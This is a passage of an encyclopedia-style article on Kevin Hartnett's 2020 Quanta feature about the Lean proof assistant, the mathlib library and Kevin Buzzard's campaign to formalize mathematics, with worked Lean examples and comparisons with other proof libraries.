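# Kevin Hartnett's 2020 Quanta article on Lean's mathlib and Kevin Buzzard

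## The article and the software it describes

*Building the Mathematical Library of the Future* is a feature article by Kevin Hartnett, published in Quanta Magazine on 1 October 2020. It describes Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs, and the volunteers who were translating ordinary mathematics into Lean's language. Quanta is an editorially independent online science magazine funded by the Simons Foundation, a private supporter of research. Hartnett was its senior writer on mathematics and computer science.

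Enthusiasts hoped that digitized mathematics would let computers grade homework, find errors in papers under review and perhaps one day discover theorems. The article's main claim is that mathematicians first had to supply Lean with the definitions and theorems that a proof takes for granted. They were starting with the content of an undergraduate degree and were about halfway through it. Most of the article is therefore about building this library, called mathlib, and little of it is about a machine that does mathematics.

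Nearly everyone Hartnett quoted was building or using mathlib. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London made the boldest claim: "We're going to digitize mathematics and it's going to make it better." Heather Macbeth of Fordham University, Patrick Massot of Paris-Saclay, Sébastien Gouëzel of Rennes and Kim Morrison, then at the University of Sydney, described the work involved. Amelia Livingston was an undergraduate learning Lean from Buzzard, and Sophie Morel of the École Normale Supérieure in Lyon had tried it at a summer workshop. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained why he did so. Assia Mahboubi of the French institute Inria had long used Coq, an older rival program, and Christian Szegedy of Google was working on AI that might one day read textbooks and translate them unaided. Hartnett quoted nobody who thought the effort a mistake, and the article's several cautions all come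 from people inside the field.

### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof that a person or an AI has written in a formal language. Formalization means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in such a language. Thomas Hales, who led the formalization of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, defines a formal proof in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In principle a person could do this by hand, but the number of steps makes software necessary in practice.

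Ordinary proofs fall far short of that standard because their readers fill the gaps. Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* describes how Buzzard, writing problem sheets for his students in his early days with Lean, was surprised to have to prove that 2 is not equal to 1. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had a similar experience in 2023, as Hartnett recounts in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. A journal would not expect a proof that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but Tao had to search mathlib for a result that covered the step. He also had to specify what kind of 3 he meant: a natural number, an integer or a real number.

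That second nuisance comes from Lean's logic, dependent type theory. Every expression has a type, so the natural number 3 and the real number 3 have different types. Types can also depend on values, which gives the theory its name. For example, the type "p is prime" depends on the value of p. Statements are themselves types, and a proof of a statement is an object of that type. Lean checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, much as a compiler checks types in ordinary code. The idea is decades older than Lean, and Hariharan's *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026) traces its use in software to Automath, which the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created in 1967. Coq, first released in 1989 and now called Rocq, has the same kind of foundation as Lean.

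Hardly anyone writes such proof objects by hand. Users call on tactics, small programs inside Lean that each carry out one kind of proof step and build the corresponding piece of the object. The kernel, a small core of Lean, then checks the finished object against the logical rules. Because of this check, even a complicated tactic full of bugs can normally do no worse than produce an object that the kernel rejects.

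The weak point is then the kernel, which can have bugs. The 2026 post *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, on the blog of Buzzard's Xena project, links to de Moura's post-mortem of a soundness bug in the kernel, a flaw that could make it accept a false statement. One protection is to run the same proof through other checkers, and de Moura told The Peterman Post, an interview series, that many independent ones exist.

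### A tool for software

De Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to prove that software does what its makers intend, where the usual practice is to test it and patch whatever breaks. He did not have mathematicians in mind. The name referred to an efficient, uncluttered design. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* says Lean's purpose was to aid mathematicians, but de Moura had told Hartnett in 2020 that "we care about software development", and his account is more reliable because he created Lean.

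Mathematicians could also use Lean because a proof, like a program, is a chain of exact steps, and a gap in a proof resembles a bug in a program. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University began setting Lean up for mathematics almost at once. According to the Simons Foundation's history, for several years after 2015 the only person besides de Moura who added code to Lean was Sebastian Ullrich, a student visiting Avigad from Karlsruhe.

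The mathematicians grew in number and kept asking for features that only they needed. De Moura tired of managing them, Morrison told Hartnett, and suggested that they start a repository of their own. They did so in 2017 and named it mathlib. Since then the program and the library have been separate projects. De Moura and Ullrich set up a nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, in 2023 to develop the program. De Moura is its chief architect and also a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, as Lorica (2026) notes in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*

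### Euclid in twenty minutes

Hartnett describes a demonstration of the program from the summer of 2020. While giving the first session of an online workshop, "Lean for the Curious Mathematician", Morrison proved in front of the audience that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

The first thing to type was the claim itself. In current Lean, with mathlib loaded, it can look like this:

```lean
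theorem infinitely_many_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, N ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

In English, the line means that for every natural number N there is a prime p that is at least N. It doesn't use the word "infinite", but it amounts to the familiar theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because if there were a largest prime, no p would work when N was the next number after it. A person has to see that connection, since Lean checks only the proof of the formal statement and has no access to what its writer had in mind. In *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*, a write-up of an interview with Hartnett, the hosts of the podcast Breaking Math warn that formal verification will not save anyone from having asked the wrong question.

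Morrison also had to supply the idea for the proof ("You're responsible for the first suggestion"), and chose a slight variation on Euclid's, from about 300 BCE. Euclid's method is to multiply the known primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves remainder 1, so its prime factors must be new. The result isn't always prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A version that suits the formal statement above uses the factorial N!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, and takes p to be the smallest factor of N! + 1 that is bigger than 1.

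Then came the outline. Morrison spent a few minutes breaking the argument into intermediate steps, each easy to prove on its own. Hartnett compares this to a chef who sets line cooks to chop an onion and simmer a stew. In current Lean an outline for the factorial version is short:

```lean
theorem infinitely_many_primes (N : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, N ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  let p := Nat.minFac (Nat.factorial N + 1)
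  have prime_p : Nat.Prime p := sorry
  have big_p : N ≤ p := sorry
  exact ⟨p, big_p, prime_p⟩
```

Lean users can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean accepts the incomplete outline with a warning, and the user can supply the missing proofs in any order.

To fill the first hole, we use a theorem already in mathlib, that the smallest factor above 1 of any number other than 1 is prime. The theorem applies to N! + 1 because N! is positive, so N! + 1 is not 1. For the second hole, suppose that p were smaller than N. Then p would be one of the numbers multiplied together in N!, so it would divide N!. We chose p to divide N! + 1 as well, so it would also divide the difference between N! and N! + 1, which is 1, but no prime divides 1. For example, if N = 5, then N! + 1 is 121, or 11 × 11, and p is 11.

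None of these facts is hard, but a user has to find each one under the name it was given in the library. Morrison used a tactic for this called "library search", which current Lean offers as `exact?`. It takes the current goal, such as showing that N! is greater than 0, searches mathlib for theorems whose conclusions match, and returns those that may prove it. During the 20-minute session, Morrison wrote some details by hand and left others to tactics. Lean checked each step along the way (Buzzard compared it to a sudoku app that buzzes at an illegal entry) and certified the whole proof at the end.

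Euclid's theorem is an easy example, partly because the proof is 2,300 years old and partly because mathlib already included primes, factorials and divisibility when Morrison started typing. A complete Lean version takes about a dozen lines, not much more than a textbook would, whereas Breaking Math's hosts say that a fully formalized proof can be twenty to a hundred times as long as the handwritten one. Without those definitions, Lean would not accept even the first line, which states the theorem. In 2020, mathlib still lacked the definitions needed to state most research mathematics, so the scene illustrates Hartnett's argument about the library better than a count of theorems could.

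### Linarith and the number 14

Hartnett gives a worked example of another tactic, linarith (short for "linear arithmetic"), which proves inequalities from other inequalities. The example assumes that a = 2 and b > a, and the tactic has to confirm that 3a + 4b > 12. In Lean, a user would type the assumptions and the goal, then the tactic's name.

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h1 : a = 2) (h2 : b > a) :
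    3 * a + 4 * b > 12 := by
  linarith
```

The tactic works by contradiction. It assumes the opposite of the goal, here that 3a + 4b is at most 12. It then tries to multiply this and the two original assumptions by numbers chosen so that adding the results cancels every a and b and leaves a false statement. Multipliers for inequalities must be zero or positive, because a negative one would reverse the inequality, but equations can take any multiplier.

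| Fact, with everything moved to the left | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| a − b < 0 (b is greater than a) | 4 | 4a − 4b < 0 |
| 3a + 4b − 12 ≤ 0 (the goal, negated) | 1 | 3a + 4b − 12 ≤ 0 |
| 2 − a = 0 (a is 2) | 7 | 14 − 7a = 0 |

When the right-hand column is added up, the coefficients of a sum to 4 + 3 − 7 = 0 and those of b to −4 + 4 = 0, leaving 14 − 12 < 0, or 2 < 0. That is false, so the negated goal cannot hold and the goal is proved. The hard part is finding the multipliers, which linarith leaves to a search routine. The kernel only has to check the simple algebra that verifies them.

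The leftover 2 is slack. Put any number c in place of 12 and the same multipliers give 14 − c < 0, which is absurd for every c up to and including 14. So the assumptions prove that 3a + 4b is greater than 14, and the 12 in the article is true but loose. No larger bound will do for real numbers: with b = 2.1 the sum is 14.4, and as b moves closer to 2 the sum comes as close to 14 as one likes. (If a and b had the type "integer", b would be at least 3 and the sum at least 18. The kind of number matters here too.)

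A failure of linarith can be as useful as a success. In his slides, *Lean*, de Moura describes how Tao was formalizing one of his own papers when the tactic could not prove a step. The step needed n − 3 > 0, but Tao had only n > 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper. Tactics also spare people tedious work. Livingston told Hartnett that two years earlier she would have had to apply the associative law herself, and that she is "very happy" every time a tactic does it for her.

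### Hartnett's book and his view of AI

Hartnett continued reporting, and his book *The Proof in the Code: How a Truth Machine Is Transforming Math and AI* went on sale on 9 June 2026. He uses "truth machine" to mean a program that can guarantee that a chain of logic is correct. The 288-page book follows de Moura and the mathematicians who adopted his program, chiefly Avigad, Buzzard, Massot and Johan Commelin, from the early years, when Lean had almost no users, to the point where AI companies needed it too.

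The chapter that Quanta excerpted is about Tao, and it reads like Morrison's demonstration on a larger scale. In November 2023 Tao set out to formalize a proof that he and three colleagues had just finished. It proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers with unusually few different sums. He split the argument into lemmas (small auxiliary results) of about five lines each, posted them in an online forum and let volunteers claim them. Lean checked the proofs, so Tao did not have to vet strangers' work. When he offered one extra task near the end, Morrison finished it within 46 minutes. The whole project took three weeks. A year later Tao tried the method on about 22 million yes-or-no questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. Volunteers settled more than 99% of them within days, though the last few took months.

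Reviewers mostly liked the book. Science News called it an inspiring story of collaboration but complained that it jumps between timelines and introduces characters without making clear why they matter. In *Quanta Books Releases The Proof in the Code*, a publicity text from the Simons Foundation, Hartnett calls Lean's effect "arguably the biggest shift in how mathematicians worked" in the history of mathematics. The foundation owns the book's publisher, Quanta Books, and has helped to pay for Lean's development.

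He has been more specific about AI. He told Publishers Weekly (2026) in April that Lean and AI "had nothing to do with each other" when he began writing, but were now "deeply intertwined". By AI he meant large language models, which can search for proofs that Lean then checks. Lean can also help to train these models, since they can learn from whether each attempt passes its check, and it can check the code they write.

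The first half of that contrast is too strong. His 2020 article had quoted Szegedy on AI that would formalize textbooks. In July 2024, a few months after Hartnett says he began, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach the silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The second half has held up better than he could have known. In April he still thought no result from AI and Lean together was "shaking the field". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the AI model Claude, and the Lean and mathlib communities had verified it by the next day, according to Quanta Books' *Essential Reading in the Age of Math 2.0* (2026).

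Between those two dates, the Breaking Math hosts asked Hartnett whether Lean might go the way of chaos theory, which was important and much talked about but became one subfield among many that most mathematicians ignore. He answered that another program could replace Lean, but that AI now produces mathematics faster than people can read it, so some formal check will have to become compulsory.

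## How mathlib is built

Morrison's demonstration relied on facts that earlier volunteers had added to mathlib. Many additions begin when someone needs such a fact and finds it missing. Sophie Morel was doing a practice exercise at the same workshop when she found that her proof needed a small linear algebra lemma that nobody had added, so she wrote it in three lines. Macbeth told Quanta Magazine that any research mathematician could look at mathlib and see 40 such gaps, and that whoever filled one got comments within 24 hours.

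### Review

A contributor submits new code as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared files that anyone can read and discuss online. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes the review process. People with a record of useful comments can recommend the request to the maintainers, of whom there were about 30 in 2025, and a maintainer makes the final decision. A bot then merges approved code, provided that all of mathlib still compiles with it. The review rule may have become stricter since then. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), at least two maintainers must review every request.

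Lean has already checked the proofs by then, so reviewers mostly ask whether mathlib has the result in another form and whether it could be more general. For example, the Ramaekers project submitted some easy lemmas about coprime numbers, such as that x and x + 1 are always coprime. The lemmas used a definition that calls two numbers coprime if some multiple of one plus some multiple of the other equals 1. mathlib has a second definition, which requires only that the two have no common factors except trivial ones like 1 and −1. The definitions agree for whole numbers but not for polynomials in two variables s and t, where s and t have only trivial common factors but no multiples of them add up to 1. The maintainers asked for matching lemmas for the second definition.

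Mathlib's maintainers may reject a lemma even if it is correct. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers submitted six computer-generated lemmas. Maintainers merged three and rejected one because the library already covered it, and the researchers didn't pursue the other two. *Sequencelib* (2026) reports that another team offered results about Sylvester's sequence (2, 3, 7, 43, ..., where each term is one more than the product of all those before it). The maintainers thought the topic too specialized for mathlib, and the team started a separate library.

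Small lemmas like Morel's can be more useful than they look. The doctoral thesis *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) gives the example of a pigeonhole result: if m pigeons go into n holes and no two share a hole, then m is at most n. mathlib had a more general theorem that implied this, but it lacked the concrete version, which is where a beginner starts. Experienced users, who write most of the library, tend not to notice the gap.

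### Choosing a definition

The same thesis warns that a new definition can easily have negative value. Other people build on it, and if it is too narrow, they have to redo their work or work with two versions. This is why Sébastien Gouëzel spent about a year on the definition of a smooth manifold, which came to 1,600 lines.

A manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does on a street map. Mathematicians describe it with overlapping maps, called charts, and the manifold is smooth if every change from one chart to another is smooth. Some manifolds have a boundary, some have infinitely many dimensions, and the coordinates can be real, complex or p-adic numbers (a number system used in number theory). Gouëzel told Hartnett that there are perhaps 10 or 20 ways to formalize a manifold. The definition he chose had to let him state 15 applications he already knew,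 without being too general to work with.

His solution was to leave several choices open. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) explains that the user supplies a model space and a collection of permitted changes of chart. The model space is a plane for a surface without an edge, a half-plane for one with an edge, and a quarter-plane for one with corners. Permitting only changes that can be differentiated k times gives one kind of manifold, and requiring them to be infinitely differentiable gives another. A theorem proved for the general definition holds for all of these.

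But such a theorem can use only what they have in common. If the definition permitted every continuous change of chart, a function could be differentiable in one chart and not in another, and calculus would be impossible. Many proofs also rely on closed balls being compact, which is true in ordinary space but not in infinite-dimensional spaces, so those proofs must also assume finite dimension.

General definitions are also hard for outsiders to recognize. In May 2020 a volunteer who was matching undergraduate topics to mathlib could not find the definition of a convergent sequence. It was there, in this form:

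```lean
Filter.Tendsto u Filter.atTop (nhds L)
```

This means that the sequence u tends to L. A filter specifies which subsets count as large. For `atTop` on the natural numbers, a set is large if it contains every number from some point on. The sequence converges to L if, for every neighbourhood of L, the set of n for which u(n) lies in that neighbourhood is large. This is the textbook definition, and with a different filter in place of `atTop`, the same line describes the limit of a function at a point or from one side. In the forum thread *Undergraduate math list*, Patrick Massot (2020) commented that someone who knows only the elementary theory can find it very hard to recognize what mathlib contains.

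Finally, a definition has to be compatible with related definitions. The distances in a metric space determine a topology, which specifies what it means for points to be close without measuring distance. The product of two metric spaces, such as the plane formed from two lines, can get its topology either from a distance defined on the product or from the topologies of the two original spaces. The results are the same, but Lean may need a proof of this every time unless the two constructions unfold to the same expression. mathlib's designers therefore included a topology in the definition of a metric space, together with a proof that it matches the distances. Both constructions then unfold to the same expression, and users never notice the problem.

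### Growth

Hartnett reported that in early October 2020 mathlib had 18,416 definitions and 38,315 theorems, with almost nothing from complex analysis or differential equations. A copy of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page from 1 June 2026 shows 107,386 definitions and 220,675 theorems, nearly six times as many of each. It also lists 588 contributors. The page has no date, so the figures may be older than the copy. *TheoremGraph*, published in June 2026, counts 351,397 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) in recent versions of the library.

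Growth on this scale makes old code harder to change. When someone renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months, and Lean warns anyone who uses it. Programs called linters catch common mistakes before human review. One flags assumptions that a proof never uses, which sometimes reveals that a theorem is more general than its author thought. The largest change was the move to Lean 4, which cannot read code written for Lean 3. Volunteers used a translation program to convert about a million lines in ten months, but they left more than 5,000 notes where the translation was awkward. About 1,500 of these notes remained in 2025.

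Time for human review is harder to find. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests in 2025, and most maintainers also have teaching or administrative work. They built a dashboard that shows how long each request has waited, and began to assign reviewers automatically by field. New requests still often get a quick review, but one on the dashboard had spent 75 days in the queue, so not everyone's experience now matches Macbeth's 24 hours. AI-written code could make the queue much longer, and Buzzard's impression in *sloplib* (2026) was that most maintainers were "kind of horrified" by the idea of admitting it.

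### The undergraduate list

The Lean community's checklist of undergraduate topics was a few months old when the article appeared. Massot had proposed it in May 2020, taking the topics from the syllabus of the agrégation, the French national examination for future high-school teachers. He hoped a fixed list would show what was missing and give newcomers something to work on.

By March 2026 the Lean community's *Undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* had about 370 entries. Its companion list, *Missing undergraduate mathematics in mathlib*, had about 190 in February, so mathlib covered roughly two-thirds of the syllabus. Mathlib once lacked complex analysis but now includes Cauchy's formulas and the maximum principle. The missing list still includes the residue theorem, the Jordan normal form, the central limit theorem, much of the theory of differential equations and nearly all of numerical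 analysis.

The two-thirds figure is rough, because some entries are a single definition and others a whole theory, and volunteers do not always keep the lists current. The special linear group, for example, appears on both. Still, contributors told Hartnett in 2020 that they hoped to finish the curriculum within a few years, and by this measure they have not. The library grew about sixfold while its coverage went from "about halfway" to two-thirds, so most of the new material probably lies outside the syllabus. The mathlib Community had written that the library had no end goal and that new theories would follow the needs and desires of the people involved, few of whom seem to need numerical analysis.

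### Wiedijk's 140 person-years

Nearly two decades before the article, Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist in Nijmegen, estimated how much work it would take to build a library of undergraduate mathematics. He calculated the estimate in *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* by multiplying five numbers.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 12 | The mathematics programmes of six Dutch universities, which were almost identical |
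| Pages per subject | 400 | A guess at the length of a thorough textbook |
| Kilobytes per page | 3 | Typical textbook text |
| Growth in formalization | 4 | Measurements in several proof assistants |
| Person-years per megabyte of formal text | 2.5 | Between about 3 for a project in Nijmegen and about 2 for the library of Mizar, a Polish proof assistant |

The first three give 14,400 kilobytes of ordinary text. Four times that is 57,600 kilobytes, or 56.25 megabytes, of formal text, which would take about 140 person-years at 2.5 person-years per megabyte. Wiedijk concluded that no individual or small group should try it alone.

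The estimate is only as reliable as its least reliable factor. A growth factor of 20, the low end of the range that Breaking Math's hosts gave for fully formalized proofs, would raise the total to about 700 person-years. Wiedijk knew that textbook proofs also leave out work by assuming basic results. Under the Jordan curve theorem, for example, a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. The theorem may take up a few lines in a book on complex analysis, but Mizar's users had already spent about four person-years on it and hadn't finished.

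mathlib has probably outgrown Wiedijk's budget. If its lines average 35 characters, the 1.9 million lines that it had in 2025 come to more than 60 megabytes. But he was pricing a systematic translation of 12 textbooks, and mathlib's volunteers have written a great deal that no undergraduate textbook contains while leaving a third of the French list undone.

### Was Coq an unplanned city?

Hartnett contrasted mathlib with the libraries of Coq, which he said "feel jumbled, like an unplanned city". Coq's users had worked on whatever interested them and defined only the objects they needed, often in their own way.

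The best counterexample is Mathematical Components, a Coq library for algebra that grew up around the long and difficult proof of the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups. The mathlib Community called it the best comparison for mathlib and described parts of its design as careful. Assia Mahboubi, who told Hartnett that Coq "has a lot of scars", co-wrote the book about Mathematical Components. Coq's developers have also tried to organize its other libraries. Palmskog (2022), in *Coq Platform and Lean comparison*, announced a paper on the Coq Platform, an official package of Coq with selected libraries and tools.

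Hartnett's description works better for Coq's libraries as a whole than for any one of them. Mathematical Components avoids some of the logic that most mathematicians take for granted, such as the rule that every statement is either true or false, but an analysis library built on it accepts that logic. Another analysis library, Coquelicot, started from Coq's standard definitions instead. Anyone who wants to use results from both traditions has to translate between them, even if the libraries ship in one package.

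Wiedijk had reached much the same judgement in *The QED manifesto revisited* in 2007, long before mathlib existed. He observed that a library could have many contributors or good organization, but that none yet had both. He counted Coq's user contributions among those with many contributors, along with the libraries of Mizar and Isabelle, another older proof assistant. The well-organized libraries, one of them written in Coq, had few contributors.

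### Had nobody tried in 50 years?

Buzzard told Hartnett that in the 50 years proof assistants had existed, "not one person" had proposed organizing a coherent body of mathematics that represented an undergraduate education.

Taken literally, this is false, and Buzzard had reason to know it. In the same 2007 paper, Wiedijk proposed "all of undergraduate mathematics" as a good first goal for a shared library. Buzzard copied that passage into the Lean forum on 23 February 2020, seven months before the article appeared (Buzzard 2020, *QED manifesto revisited*). Wiedijk had also written that he would believe in a Wikipedia-like approach when he saw it happening, and Buzzard thought of asking him whether he could see it now.

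The ambition goes back at least to the QED manifesto, an anonymous pamphlet of 1994 that called for a computer library of all important mathematics. The mathlib Community cited it when admitting that they were "certainly not the first to profess this goal". Paulson (2026), in *Why not just use Lean?*, points out that by 1977 Jutting had formalized a whole textbook, Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, in Automath. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, says that John Harrison's 1996 thesis covered much of basic real analysis, including limits, differentiation and power series.

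Mizar is the most serious objection. Its users founded their library in 1989 so that new work could build on everything already in it, and Paulson (2026), in *Mizar*, treats that library as the forerunner of Isabelle's archive and of mathlib. *Enhancement of properties in Mizar* lists among its tasks building a comprehensive database for mathematicians and education, and formalizing entire books. Mizar's library has required review of contributions since 2006, more than a decade before mathlib existed, and is still the larger of the two.

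| Library | Proof assistant | Lines around 2019 | Lines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizar Mathematical Library | Mizar | 3.1 million | 3.7 million |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Isabelle | 2.3 million | 4.8 million |
| mathlib | Lean | 140,000 | 1.9 million |
| Mathematical Components | Coq | 110,000 | 150,000 |

The earlier figures come from The mathlib Community and the later ones from Baanen and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable, because mathlib's first figure leaves out blank lines and comments, and about half of the articles in Isabelle's archive analyse or verify algorithms.

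Isabelle's users discussed the article on their own forum. A user named Mark asked whether Isabelle had an undergraduate list like Lean's. Manuel Eberl didn't think so, but said that Isabelle had a fair amount of real and complex analysis, differential equations, number theory and probability. It therefore already had material in both of the subjects that Hartnett named as mathlib's main gaps. Eberl said that algebra was weaker, with no Galois theory. Coq's users discussed the article too. According to a line copied from their discussion into the Isabelle thread, Lean's list came from the French syllabus.

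Buzzard's remark still has a good defence if we take it to be about organizing the work, not just proposing it. Wiedijk had concluded that Mizar's library did not yet meet his goal, because many of its articles were about advanced topics or computer science and nobody had worked through the standard textbooks in order. Isabelle had much of the content but no list to show what was missing. Buzzard's slides, *Formalising Undergraduate Mathematics*, give an example from his own teaching. His third-year students learned that the class group of a number field (a measure of how far unique factorization fails there) is finite. Gauss knew the basics of the subject, but the theorem could not even be stated in any proof assistant.

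## Kevin Buzzard's campaign to formalize mathematics

Buzzard is a number theorist who had written very little code before 2017. In *The future of mathematics?*, a talk at Microsoft Research, Buzzard (2019) dates his interest to June 2017, when he came across an online question about the Coq proof of the odd order theorem. He played with Coq for two weeks, then saw a talk by Hales and realized that perhaps nothing, in theory, stopped people from formalizing all of mathematics.

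In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture using a computer, which checked some 23,000 inequalities. Buzzard writes in *The rise of formalism in mathematics* that five years later the Annals of Mathematics told Hales its referees could not completely certify the proof. Hales and more than 20 others then spent 12 years formalizing it. In the 2017 talk, Hales proposed a database of the definitions and theorem statements of modern mathematics. Computer scientists had done most of the formalizing until then, and he argued that this had to change. Buzzard chose Lean because of Hales and made recruiting other mathematicians his main goal.

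### The Xena Project

Buzzard began with students. In 2017 he started a blog and a Thursday-evening club at Imperial, both called Xena, where undergraduates would learn Lean and use it on the mathematics in their courses. Many came the first week, but attendance soon fell because, he said, nobody knew what they were doing. Only Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau stayed, and both became better at Lean than he was. In the summer of 2018 Imperial paid for a project in which 20 students worked on formalizing the curriculum. By September 2019 twelve undergraduates had code in mathlib. The students' work included the fundamental theorem of algebra (every non-constant polynomial has a complex root) and the sine, cosine and exponential functions.

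Later accounts make the club sound bigger. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by a colleague, Buzzard recruited a couple of hundred undergraduates every year. That figure may include everyone who met Lean in his lectures, since he planned to put all the homework for his first-year course into Lean from October 2019. The students complained mostly about practical problems, such as having little documentation for beginners and needing the command line to install Lean on Windows.

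Within a few months of Hales's talk, Buzzard and some students had formalized schemes, the basic objects of modern algebraic geometry. The work was fairly straightforward, and he was shocked to learn afterwards that nobody had done it in any other proof assistant. It hadn't been done because the people using those systems weren't interested in schemes.

The undergraduate library also had a longer-term purpose. The Xena Project page from about 2020 says the rough idea was to show the finished library to an AI "and see if it can become a maths expert".

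### Why digitize mathematics?

Buzzard had two main reasons. The first was that digitizing something lets people use it in new ways, which he told Quanta Magazine was "just fundamentally obvious". In *What is the point of computers?* (Buzzard, 2021), he used music as an example. He had hundreds of records, tapes and CDs in his office and loft, while his children kept their music in the cloud. Digital music had also changed how musicians reached their fans, which few people would have guessed when the first CDs appeared. He expected digitizing mathematics to lead to searchable databases of theorems, instant feedback for undergraduates, and papers in which a reader could unfold any step to see the details, but he did not claim to know what else would follow.

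He also used this argument to recruit researchers. Such tools need definitions from every specialty, and mathematicians would have to supply them ("It has to be us," he wrote) because most computer scientists know nothing about, say, non-commutative Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory.

The other reason was nervousness about the research literature. Hartnett reported that large areas of mathematics have never been fully written down and are known only to a few specialists. In other areas, the foundations are written down but are too long for anyone to check completely, so mathematicians rely on the author's reputation. Buzzard called this a "system of elders," in which senior experts decide that a proof is right and everyone else accepts it. He believed that no human, alive or dead, knew all the details of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He also said that his community accepted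 proofs whose authors promised to supply 100 missing pages later. Still, he thought the chance that some of the "great castles are built on sand" was small, though above zero.

### Perfectoid spaces

Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial were not persuaded. They asked whether the software could tell them anything new, and in 2019 his answer was "Not yet". He blamed fashion as well as trust in the elders. The odd order theorem had helped John Thompson win a Fields Medal in 1970, but by 2019 few research students worked on anything like it, and a formal proof of it impressed nobody in Buzzard's circle. Perfectoid spaces, by contrast, were the subject of talks all over the world. Peter Scholze had introduced them in 2012, and by late 2017 it was an open secret that he would win a Fields Medal for them. Buzzard and Massot independently thought of formalizing the definition, and Commelin joined them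 in 2018.

Perfectoid spaces belong to a geometry based on the p-adic numbers, where p is a prime. Two p-adic numbers are close if a high power of p divides their difference. When p is 5, for example, 1 is closer to 626 than to 2, because 626 − 1 is 5⁴. Some results from ordinary calculus fail for these numbers. For example, a function can be 1 on multiples of 5 and 0 on all other 5-adic integers. Any 5-adic integer close enough to a multiple of 5 is itself a multiple of 5, so the function never changes over short distances. Its derivative is therefore 0 everywhere, even though it isn't constant.

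In the 1990s Roland Huber dealt with this by adding extra points to the space, which made the troublesome function discontinuous. He called the results adic spaces. A perfectoid space is, roughly speaking, an adic space on which many functions have pth roots. Scholze showed how to pass from such a space to a partner space where p equals 0. Algebra is often easier there (for example, (x + y)ᵖ is xᵖ + yᵖ), and mathematicians can apply some of what they learn to the original space.

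Defining such an object in Lean is hard because the definition contains theorems. A manifold locally looks like a ball, and to state this in Lean you first have to prove that a ball is a topological space, which is easy. A perfectoid space locally looks like a standard piece made from a certain kind of ring. Lean requires a proof that this piece has a topology, a ring of functions for each open set, and a way of measuring the size of functions near each point. That proof took most of the effort. According to Hartnett, the finished definition combined more than 3,000 other definitions and 30,000 connections between them, from algebra, topology and geometry. It took eight months and about 16,000 lines of code.

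The perfectoid spaces project depended closely on mathlib. *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (Buzzard, Commelin and Massot, 2019) reports that part of the work stopped for a week until mathlib's maintainers merged a fix. Lean had derived the same algebraic structure on the ideals of a ring in two ways and could not verify that the results agreed, a problem much like the one with the two topologies on a product of metric spaces.

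The three could do almost nothing with the result. The only perfectoid space they had constructed was the empty one, and even that took some work. Stating Scholze's theorems would have been an achievement, and they estimated that proving them would take "many person-decades". The definition itself also had a gap. Mathematicians describe the topology on the standard pieces in two ways, which are equivalent by a published theorem. Formalizing that theorem would probably have taken months, so the team picked one description. Anyone checking that their definition matches the usual one therefore has to trust a proof on paper. Massot found it "a bit ridiculous" that Lean had a definition of perfectoid spaces but no complex analysis.

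This is why Buzzard called the project a "gimmick" when he spoke to Hartnett, though he wasn't disowning it. In 2019 he had asked whether it was serious research or an elaborate publicity stunt, and answered, "Maybe both." The research tested whether Lean could handle an object this complicated without running out of memory, and whether mathematicians with no computer science degree could do the work. It succeeded on both counts. The project also brought publicity, as mathematics departments invited the mathematicians to speak and the American, British and French mathematical societies' magazines asked for articles.

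A more important response came shortly after Hartnett's article appeared. Scholze was building a theory called condensed mathematics with Dustin Clausen, and the whole theory rested on one very technical theorem. At the end of 2020 he asked Buzzard whether the Imperial study group had checked every detail of the proof. It had not, and Scholze had heard the same from others. He suggested that perhaps only he and Clausen had read it carefully, and that this might still be true after peer review. He then challenged users of proof assistants to check it. Within six months, a team led by Commelin formalized the difficult intermediate result and simplified parts of the argument, and Scholze became much less worried. The proof was right, but Buzzard could now point out that Scholze, a Fields medallist, had shared his worry about an important proof, and that the proof was Scholze's own.

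### The case against

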